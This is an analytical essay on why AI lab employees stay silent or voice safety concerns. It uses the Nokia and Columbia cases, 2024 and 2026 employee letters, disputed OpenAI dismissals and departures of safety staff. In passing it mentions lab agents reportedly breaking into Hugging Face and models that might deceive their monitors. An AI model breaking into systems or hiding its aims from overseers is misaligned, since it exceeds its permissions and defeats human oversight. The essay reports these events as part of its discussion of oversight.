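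The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had lost. People explaining a failure might rather remember being afraid of the boss than being wrong about the iPhone. Vuori and Huy reduced this problem by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking their accounts against documents from the time, some of which also mentioned an atmosphere of fear. They showed their explanation to 23 of the interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. This is reassuring, but most of them could also accept that explanation without much discomfort.

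Fear alone can't explain the result either, because Apple's managers were reportedly afraid of Steve Jobs. Vuori and Huy suggest that Jobs understood the technology too well to be misled about it, whereas no one on Nokia's top team had real expertise in software. Many lab leaders are trained researchers, so they may be harder to fool than Nokia's leaders were. But even an expert can't yet inspect a model and see whether it is hiding its aims, the way they could inspect an unfinished phone and see what is missing.

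### Lost doubts about Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is better documented, because investigators could read emails and transcripts from the time. On 16 January, about 80 seconds into the flight, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

Engineers noticed the impact on film the day after launch, and the head of their group immediately asked for military images of the wing. Engineers assessing the damage made two more requests on the sixth day of the flight, and shuttle managers turned the idea down on the seventh. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that the engineers were in an impossible position, because they needed pictures to show how serious the damage was but had to show that it was serious before they could get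 any images. Managers would consider asking for images only if there was a "mandatory need", and when investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged.

Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the assessment team, wrote an email that day calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and citing the NASA safety posters telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later explained that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the images through another channel, but Rocha declined because he doubted the team could persuade the managers without definitive data. Despite NASA's posters, he was following two of the rules that Detert and Edmondson described eight years later.

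The engineers' doubts were then conveyed less strongly at each step up the management chain. On 24 January the team presented its analysis, which found no threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain it was. The analysts had used a tool to predict damage from a piece of debris 400 times larger than the standard one in its database. An hour later, the manager who had heard the briefing summarised it for the mission's senior managers. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but did not show them the charts. The chair of the meeting, Linda Ham, asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and he agreed. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

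Managers' unwillingness to listen was only part of the problem. On 27 January a manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed that the foam posed no threat to the flight, and they all said yes. Yet most structural engineers at the centre, and the members of the assessment team, still wanted pictures of the wing. If the manager had asked what they most wanted to find out before the landing, he would probably have heard about the pictures. A lab leader could make the same mistake by asking staff whether they agree that a model is safe to release.

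When investigators asked members of the team why they hadn't been more vocal, they said they expected ridicule from peers and managers. Managers replied that engineers with a safety concern had a duty to report it. CAIB thought managers had perhaps an even greater duty to provide ways to report concerns, and wrote that managers failed to hear the engineers partly because of "their not asking or listening".

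Better communication might not have saved the crew. The board judged that another shuttle could conceivably have rescued them only if managers had established before the seventh day that the damage could be catastrophic. Rocha wrote his email on the seventh day, so even if he had sent it, it might have come too late. The first request for images, five days earlier, would have left enough time.

### How much does silence tell a leader?

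Leaders often end a meeting by asking whether anyone has concerns, and are reassured when nobody answers. The more likely a worried employee is to speak up, the more reassuring that silence should be.

Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that 10 or 30 people in the room are worried about a release, and that each worried person speaks up with probability 5%, independently of the others. If 10 are worried, the chance that nobody speaks is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If 30 are worried, it is 0.95^30, or about 0.21. After a silent meeting, the chance that 30 people are worried falls from 50% to 0.21 / (0.60 + 0.21), or about 26%. The silence is evidence that fewer people are worried, but it isn't strong enough to rule out 30.

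Now suppose each worried person speaks only 1% of the time. The chance of silence becomes 0.90 if 10 people are worried and 0.74 if 30 are. The chance that 30 people are worried falls only from 50% to 45%, so the leader learns almost nothing from the quiet meeting.

In such a company, a single objection is much better evidence that many people are worried. If exactly one person speaks up, the chance that 30 are worried rises to 71%. Where worried people speak up 5% of the time, the chance is about 52% after one objection. Leaders of quiet companies therefore have the most reason to take a lone critic seriously, but they may be the least likely to do so, because everyone else appears to disagree.

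Assuming that people decide independently overstates how much silence tells us. Of the 34 people in the 2003 interviews who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the mood of the meeting stops everyone from speaking, and that otherwise each worried person has a 10% chance of speaking. Each worried person's overall chance of speaking is still 5%, but silence now lowers the chance that 30 people are worried only to about 44%.

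Leaders can estimate how often worried employees speak up by comparing meetings with anonymous surveys. If 20 people say in a survey that a release worries them, and one of them said so at the meeting, about 5% of the worried employees spoke up. Without this comparison, a leader can't tell whether a quiet meeting means that few people are worried or that worried people aren't speaking.

### Waiting for proof

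Concerns about uncertain risks are especially easy to withhold. An employee who catches a colleague faking expenses can point to the receipts, but one who suspects that a model is deceiving its monitors may have only a few odd transcripts, each with an innocent explanation. An employee who follows the rule about having solid data first will then wait to speak up.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive and won't mention it until that chance reaches 50%. Each week the engineer sees one odd result that is twice as likely if the model is deceptive as if it isn't. The engineer's estimate rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. If the company releases the model after three weeks, the engineer will have said nothing. Several engineers with different odd results could each be waiting like this, even though their combined evidence might already put the chance above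 50%.

At NASA, too, stronger evidence may have been easier to get than anyone realised. *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (Rocha, 2011), a talk to colleagues, presents a simple calculation showing that the foam hit the wing with thousands of pounds of force, more than its heat-resistant panels could withstand. Rocha said the assessment team should have done this calculation during the flight. He was speaking with hindsight, and he acknowledged that managers had only weak evidence to weigh at the time. But an engineer who mentions a half-formed worry early gives colleagues a chance to think of the calculation that would settle it.

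The shuttle managers made this harder by requiring engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe. OpenAI's rule for serious monitoring alerts is better in this respect, because staff must pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm was false. Employees with a hunch don't get the same benefit of the doubt. Leaders could give them some by setting a low threshold for raising concerns, such as any problem that an engineer thinks has at least a 5% chance of being serious.

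They would then have to accept many false alarms. An engineer who raises ten separate concerns, each with a 10% chance of being right, will be wrong about nine of them on average, and has a 35% chance of being wrong about all ten. Even if the engineer judged the risks perfectly, a manager who counts only the concerns that prove right will see an alarmist. Colleagues will notice how the manager reacts, just as OpenAI's staff may draw conclusions from the disputed dismissals of two safety researchers. A fairer manager would ask whether each concern was reasonable given what the engineer knew at the time.

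Even leaders who have learned this can forget it. After the accident, NASA gave worried engineers several new channels, including anonymous forms at mission meetings and a process for appealing to the head of the agency. Eight years later, Rocha told his colleagues that managers listen to everything just after an accident, but less as time passes. Managers were already inviting dissent less strongly than before.

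## How have staff dissented, and how have leaders responded?

Employees who are afraid to object alone can object as a group. A manager can quietly sideline one dissenter but not a thousand, especially if the chief executive is one of them. The two best-known letters from lab employees about the dangers of AI appeared in June 2024 and July 2026, and the companies responded to them very differently.

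### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. They wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, as The Spokesman-Review reported.

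They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics by withholding pay or equity they have already earned.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
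4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request was the hardest for a company to grant, because it meant promising in advance not to punish some leaks. The signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed, but did not say who decides whether that process has failed. A board may believe it listened to a concern and rejected it for good reasons, while the employee believes the board ignored it.

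Six of the 13 signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person then working at a lab who signed by name. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed, said he had left the company because he "lost hope that they would act responsibly".

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. Google declined to comment. A hotline partly meets the second request, but OpenAI did not commit to any of the four in its reply. That August, Kokotajlo, who had already left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what employees could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's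 request for comment.

### A petition the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the technology might then develop too fast for people to understand or control. Their one request was for the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

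The signatories wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with a third party making sure that everyone did. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The petition had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 1,224 the next, and 1,324 by early August, when Willison wrote about it. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

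Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were not among the signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi noted that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was also conspicuously missing. The post also relayed a rough calculation of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening, based on headcounts estimated from LinkedIn.

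| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Company's response | Top executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Endorsed the petition | Amodei signed |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Endorsed the petition | Altman did not sign |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | No immediate reply to CNN | Hassabis did not sign |

The share of staff who signed is highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, also signed. Staff may not have been following his lead, since Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, and they might have signed in similar numbers even if he hadn't.

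A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 62 signatories from Meta. The company declined to comment (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). But on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). He also argued that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions" (Semafor). Signing the same words was therefore safer at Anthropic than at Meta.

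### What changes when leaders join

Signers of the 2024 letter asked companies to give up some of their power over employees, while signers of the 2026 petition asked the government to act. People could therefore sign the petition without criticising their employer, and those at Anthropic were agreeing with their boss. The day after the petition appeared, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

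This support probably made the petition bigger and milder. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, called the petition "softpedaling". He objected to its opening, which describes a good outcome from AI as "not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that nobody would keep a bridge open if it had those odds of collapsing. thezvi agreed that the opening was too soft, but thought the petition was about as blunt as it could be without losing important signatures.

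A signature is also weaker evidence of the signer's views when leaders support the petition. Suppose 30% of a lab's staff are very worried about the pace of AI. If 10% of the very worried staff and 2% of the others sign, about 68% of the signatories are very worried. If only 1% of the very worried staff and 0.05% of the others dare to sign a letter attacking their employer, there will be far fewer signatures, but about 90% of them will come from very worried people. Leaders who compare 13 critics with 1,300 petitioners could easily misjudge which group is more upset.

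The signatories' comments are more informative than the total. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, raised the possibility of "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. A few comments were plainly dissent. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google, worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely.

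Even with this much official support, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories (267 of 1,134) stayed anonymous. Dozens of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed near the top, so his signature clearly didn't make everyone comfortable giving their names. Those who stayed anonymous may have been worried about strangers on the internet, future employers or their immigration status, so their anonymity doesn't prove that they feared their managers.

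Signing the petition alongside staff has benefits. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI lab Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would create "common knowledge", meaning that everyone worried about the pace of research would know that the others were worried too. An engineer at OpenAI can also now remind Pachocki and Chen of what they signed, but the petition doesn't commit either of them to doing anything. Schulman said he would like labs to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

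Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was less patient, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answered that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both later paused some of their work without waiting for their rivals, which partly supports Sinofsky's point. But a pause of a few weeks does a company much less harm than falling a whole generation of models behind.

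The 2024 signatories' main demands are still a more useful test of how leaders treat dissent than whether those leaders support a petition to the government. A leader can sincerely support such a petition and still react badly when an employee shares something the company wanted to keep private.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About two months after the petition, OpenAI fired three employees who had signed it. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were safety researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang helped lead its work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing", which the petition popularized. OpenAI's head of safety at the time had also signed, so signing did little to identify anyone as a critic.

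The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They gave their own version on 8 October in posts on X and in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, sent to three groups that oversee or advise on safety at the company.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. He said OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to Forlini, Korbak also said that the head of safety told him "they no longer trust me", and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, and OpenAI was still writing the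 relevant policies while it took place.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure people can still monitor models' reasoning, which required a lot of contact with outsiders. He said that he discussed the work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believes OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

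Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email, which she said the company had given her for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. Messages to the executive appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from hers. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. In her post on X, she warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

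All three denied being the source for an article in The Information about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which had raised concerns that future models would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their work on limiting such models. They also denied telling the press about their dismissals. Colleagues had been passing around a rumour about the sharing of a board-level memo, but the three said nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

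They ended with three recommendations, all about the company's future conduct. None of the three asked for their jobs back.

- OpenAI should keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company. Altman had said on 12 September that independent evaluators would get ongoing access like that of employees, and the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit it.
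- OpenAI should preserve its ability to monitor its models, and neither it nor its rivals should go ahead with changes that make monitoring harder while safety depends on it.
- OpenAI should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. They asked the company to reaffirm this publicly and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

They also asked OpenAI to share the letter widely with its staff.

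### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. In the 9 October statement, it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

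The two sides contradict each other less than they appear to. OpenAI could have fired Korbak for what he sent to METR without objecting to the safety concerns he was discussing. Balesni could have had general support from executives for his project and still have shared a document that none of them had approved. The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls them clear, but Korbak and his colleagues say the company was making some of them up as it went along and that their conduct had been normal a month earlier.

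The dispute had changed little by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still citing violations of its rules and the researchers were still saying they had been doing their jobs.

Neither side has published the documents that would settle the matter, though they probably exist. OpenAI has not said which policy each person broke, what information was involved, who received it or whether any harm followed. The researchers' letter describes approvals, redactions and requests to IT, but doesn't reproduce them. Both sides may have decent reasons for this, since former employees usually still have to keep company secrets and employers are generally careful about publishing personnel files.

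| Researcher | What is in dispute | Records that could test the account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communication with METR | His messages, and the policy in force on the day he sent each one |
| Balesni | Material shared for work with other companies | The versions he sent, and his managers' replies |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | Her requests to IT, and a log of what she opened and when |

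The three cases could have different answers. Wang's is the easiest to check, because IT systems normally record the time of a request. If she asked for her access to end and reported her mistake within minutes, it is hard to see why OpenAI needed to do more than fix her inbox. If she instead opened many of the executive's messages over several weeks, OpenAI has a much stronger case. The company has made it harder to judge the employees individually by talking about "the three employees" and a "pattern", and the researchers did the same by writing a joint letter.

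### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute two years earlier. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo first reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing a person with knowledge of the situation. It was not clear what the two were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman five months before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* placed the firings in the aftermath of that power struggle.

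Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and he shared it with members of the board after a serious security incident. He said the human resources department then gave him an official warning and told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

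The alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said this was normal at OpenAI at the time, and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential about the rest, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him he was being fired, rather than warned again, because of the security memo.

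OpenAI denied this. It told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security.

Both disputes are about whether sharing information was misconduct or an ordinary part of safety work. In each, the employee says he checked the material first and followed the customs of the time. The 2026 case is more awkward for OpenAI in one respect, because the company had itself asked METR to investigate and made Korbak its contact, whereas Aschenbrenner chose his own three readers. But Aschenbrenner had bypassed his managers and gone to the board, which gives people more reason to suspect that his managers resented him.

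OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly sharing too much information, after he had complained that the company protected its secrets too little. His case doesn't fit a simple split between safety researchers who want openness and executives who want secrecy. A person can consistently favor tighter security and still share some research ideas, since a model's design is worth stealing and a list of ideas for making AGI safe may not be. But the company and the employee have to agree on which information needs protection.

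### Why colleagues can't tell

Most OpenAI employees have never seen the evidence in either case. They know that colleagues who worked on safety and talked to outsiders lost their jobs, and that the company said they had broken its rules. From this, employees can't easily tell whether the company was enforcing its rules or using them as an excuse to punish dissent.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that her managers punish dissent under cover of other rules. Also suppose that managers who do this have a 30% chance of dismissing a well-known critic in a given year, while fair managers have a 10% chance of dismissing one for a real breach. If her managers dismiss such a critic without giving details, she should raise her estimate from 20% to 43%. She would reach the same estimate even if the breach was real and serious, because she can't see it.

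Now suppose the company can point to a clear written rule and explain roughly how the employee broke it. If fair managers can do this after 80% of such dismissals and vindictive ones after only 20%, her estimate should fall to 16%, lower than before anyone was dismissed. A justified dismissal can therefore make staff either more or less willing to speak up, depending on what the company can show them.

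Staff who believe everything OpenAI says may fall silent too. If three experienced people thought they were following the rules and were wrong, a fourth can't be sure of following them either. If someone sent an outside evaluator 20 messages a week, about 1,000 a year, and each had a one in 2,000 chance of including something that managers later called a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 39%. For a colleague who sent 20 messages a year, it would be 1%. Vague rules therefore put the most pressure on people like Korbak, whose job is to talk to outsiders. The safest response for them is to send fewer messages or leave out anything interesting.

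Vague rules also make selective punishment easy. If 40 out of 100 researchers have shared a draft in a way that somebody could call a breach, managers can dismiss the three they find most annoying and truthfully say that each broke the rules. So proving that Aschenbrenner or Korbak broke a rule would not settle why OpenAI fired him. The company would also need to show how it treated others who did the same thing.

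In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". To interpret the case, staff would have needed someone they trusted to look at the evidence, which a policy on talking to outsiders would not have provided.

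It is unclear how far OpenAI's employees have stopped speaking up. The main witnesses to a chilling effect are the people OpenAI fired and Kokotajlo, who had already left when he described one in 2024. They know the company well but have reason to think the worst of it. Axios found plenty of sources for its November story about unreleased models, so some people were still willing to take a risk. That isn't very reassuring for OpenAI, because employees who no longer trust the internal channels may be more likely to call a reporter.

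OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy promises to protect good-faith disagreement, but the company can keep that promise and still dismiss someone for mishandling information. An employee needs to know before emailing METR whether the company will treat the email as a concern or as a leak, and the policy doesn't settle that either.

### Secrets worth keeping

OpenAI has good reasons to control what its researchers share. An investigation of a break-in can reveal stolen passwords and unfixed security flaws. A description of how a company trains its best model could save a rival months of work. Executives also need to discuss salaries, hiring and legal advice privately by email. Someone who repeatedly ignores those needs is a danger to the company, even if their motives are excellent. An employer can't keep a person in a sensitive job merely because dismissing them would look bad.

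Working with other labs is riskier and harder to manage than working with an outside evaluator the company has invited, because other labs are competitors. An evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement, and its report may help the company. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination. A lab could reasonably want a lawyer to approve what Balesni sent to competitors, even if it let Korbak talk freely to METR.

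Confidentiality also limits how well a company can defend itself. If an employee leaked an unpublished training method, OpenAI couldn't prove the leak in public without describing the method. If the leak was about a colleague, OpenAI couldn't explain what happened without embarrassing that person. A company in this position will sound evasive even when it is right, so it needs another way to convince its staff.

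However, none of this justifies keeping the rules themselves vague. Staff can know that unfixed security flaws are off limits without knowing what the flaws are. Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only in conversation. Secrecy doesn't explain that either, because he already knew everything he had allegedly shared.

### What clear rules would contain

A usable policy would start by listing the approved outside organisations and the employees who may talk to each. It would then sort information into what those employees can share freely, what they need approval to share and what they can never share. With METR, for example, they might be free to share test results and transcripts, need approval for details of training methods, and be barred from sharing working passwords. Employees seeking approval would need to know whom to ask and how soon to expect an answer, since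 their manager may be on holiday during an investigation that lasts six days.

Approvals should be in writing, so that the company can refute false claims of permission and employees can prove they had it if a manager forgets. Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout. If he did so by email under a policy like this, he and OpenAI would have little to dispute.

The policy also has to cover unforeseen situations, because outside help matters most in emergencies. At the start of the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could have named one person to decide what METR could see, and told Korbak that he would be safe if he followed that person's decisions. If the company tightened a rule partway through, the change would apply only to what he sent afterwards.

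Accidents need a separate rule. An employee who opens the wrong email and reports it at once has done what the company should want. If people expect to be dismissed for reporting such mistakes, they will stop reporting them, and the company will learn about its faulty inboxes much later. A good policy would promise not to dismiss anyone for an honest mistake reported within, say, 24 hours, though it could make exceptions for people who keep making the same mistake.

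When the company dismisses someone who works on safety, it should give that person the reason in writing and a chance to answer before the decision is final. Someone outside the person's chain of command should then review the evidence, including how managers treated others who did the same thing. A board committee could do this, but employees would find a reviewer they helped choose more convincing. The reviewer could tell all employees which rule the person broke and whether the penalty was normal, without revealing the confidential information involved. The 2024 signatories similarly asked for an independent organisation to receive concerns about risk.

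Clear rules can still be bad. "Never talk to anyone outside the company without a lawyer's approval" is clear, but it would end most of the cooperation that Korbak, Balesni and Wang wanted to protect. If a company publishes its rules, employees can at least see how strict they are and argue about them before anyone breaks one.

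## Do people stay or leave because of what they are told about risk?

Most of the best-known people who left a lab over safety already thought the danger was grave, often because it was their job to study it. They left over what the lab's leaders were doing about it, and hardly any complained that the leaders had hidden the danger from them.

Departing employees' statements need to be read with care, because people often leave for several reasons and announce the ones that sound best. A researcher with a better-paid job lined up, for example, will seldom mention the salary. A farewell may also be polite partly because of a non-disparagement agreement.

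### Distrust of leaders

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had clashed personally.

Amodei's own account of why he left OpenAI is milder. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the company's deal with Microsoft was the reason, and said it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, so he had little need for Altman to tell him what the models could do.

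Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, also left because he distrusted its leaders. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said his doubts began before the board fired Altman. Then three directors who cared about long-term safety lost their seats, which "sort of sealed the deal". He admitted he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

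Kokotajlo said that in 2022 the plan had been to test AI for long-term dangers, get companies to promise how they would react when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and use those promises as a template for laws. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. Employees who have been told a great deal about the risk can still leave because the company no longer seems to be doing what it said it would.

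Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 for a similar reason, though her concern was advertising. She had spent two years helping to guide safety policies and shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI had promised to label ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but she wrote in The New York Times that it was building an economic engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She didn't object to ads as such. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, fairly sums up her argument, so more candour about catastrophic risk would not have kept her.

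### Disagreement about the danger, and too few resources

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in late 2024. Two months later, he wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would survive until he retired. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and said no lab had solved alignment. He criticized the whole industry, arguing that rivals who cut corners can push even a responsible lab to speed up. He has since become more critical of Anthropic in particular, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

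Fear of AI's dangers doesn't determine who leaves. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, giving up his shares there, Evan Hubinger said Coxon was right about the danger but stayed to work on alignment. They disagreed about where someone worried about AI could do the most good, and a better risk estimate from Amodei would not have settled that.

Jan Leike thought OpenAI was the right place for his work until his team couldn't get what it needed. When he left in May 2024, he first announced only "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported. A few days later he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and had "finally reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained about a shortage of computing power, which OpenAI had promised his team and reportedly failed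 to deliver. He had not given up on frontier labs, since he soon joined Anthropic to do similar work.

Leike's is the clearest case of someone leaving over resources, but it also shows how hard it is to separate that reason from a loss of trust. A researcher who is refused computing power will start to doubt the people refusing it. If they had refused Leike less often, he might have trusted them longer.

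### Freedom to publish

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, resigned in October 2024. He wrote on Substack that he wanted to be more independent and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he accepted that a company needs some limits.

Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, he and the leaders agreed about the problem when he left. Obsolete's *End of an Era* found hints of larger frustrations in his post and noted that OpenAI was disbanding his team. He had been among the first employees to call for Altman's return in 2023, so he was not a longtime opponent of Altman.

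Google DeepMind's researchers have had the same problem for more commercial reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some sensitive papers on generative AI, to keep rivals from using its work. Researchers found it harder to publish anything that exposed a weakness in a product. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, thinks these rules weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

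A ban on publishing also limits what colleagues learn about risk. Brundage could presumably tell Altman anything in a meeting, but a published paper lets every employee read the argument and outside experts evaluate it.

### Leaving without complaint

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research. He said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research. His account contradicts what Leike had said three months earlier. Schulman may have been polite, or he may have received more support as a co-founder than Leike's team did.

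Ilya Sutskever also left without complaining publicly, although he had once tried to remove Altman. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", then started a rival company. Fortune (2024) reported that four months after he left, investors had put $1 billion into his new company and only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained at OpenAI.

Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted friendly goodbyes in February 2026. With them gone, half of the founding members had left. Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

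Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic that same week is the hardest to classify. He had joined the company in 2023 and had led its safeguards research team since early 2025. He worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on why chatbots flatter their users (Landymore, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). His letter to colleagues warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one (quoted in Hawley (2026), *A 'World in Peril'*). He planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

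Sharma was more critical in one sentence, where he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this as a hint that Anthropic doesn't practise what it preaches, but he may have meant people in general, himself included. The quoted parts of the letter describe pressure to "set aside what matters most" but don't accuse any leader of hiding a risk, so they are weak evidence for any theory about how leaders' candour affects whether people stay or leave.

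### How many safety staff left OpenAI?

In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people to work on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained. He described "people sort of individually giving up" during the year.

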